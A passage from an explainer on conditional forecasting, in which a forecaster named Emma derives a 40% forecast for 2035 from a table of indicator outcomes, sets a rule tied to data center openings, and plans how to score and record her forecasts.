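|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 80% |
| Yes | No | 25% | 40% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 60% |
| No | No | 40% | 10% |

Her present forecast of 40% is the average of the last column, weighted by the chances. She also decides that if fewer than 6 of the 9 gigawatts of data centers have opened by the end of September 2027, she will lower the chance of the first indicator from 50% to 35%, which lowers her forecast for 2035 to 34%. If the condition fails, the 2035 forecast no longer counts, but she can still score any indicator that resolved before then.

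The full plan contains seven probabilities: one for the first indicator, two for the second (depending on the first), and four for the event. Researchers will be able to score at most three of them against what happens, and only one of those three will be about jobs. To test whether people's conditional probabilities are accurate, researchers would need many such records on questions with different causes.

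Emma may learn something by 2029 that makes her rule look wrong, and she shouldn't have to follow it. But if she departs from it, she should write down the date and her reason, and keep the rule's forecast next to her new one. In 2035 she can then score both forecasts to see whether departing from her original rule helped.
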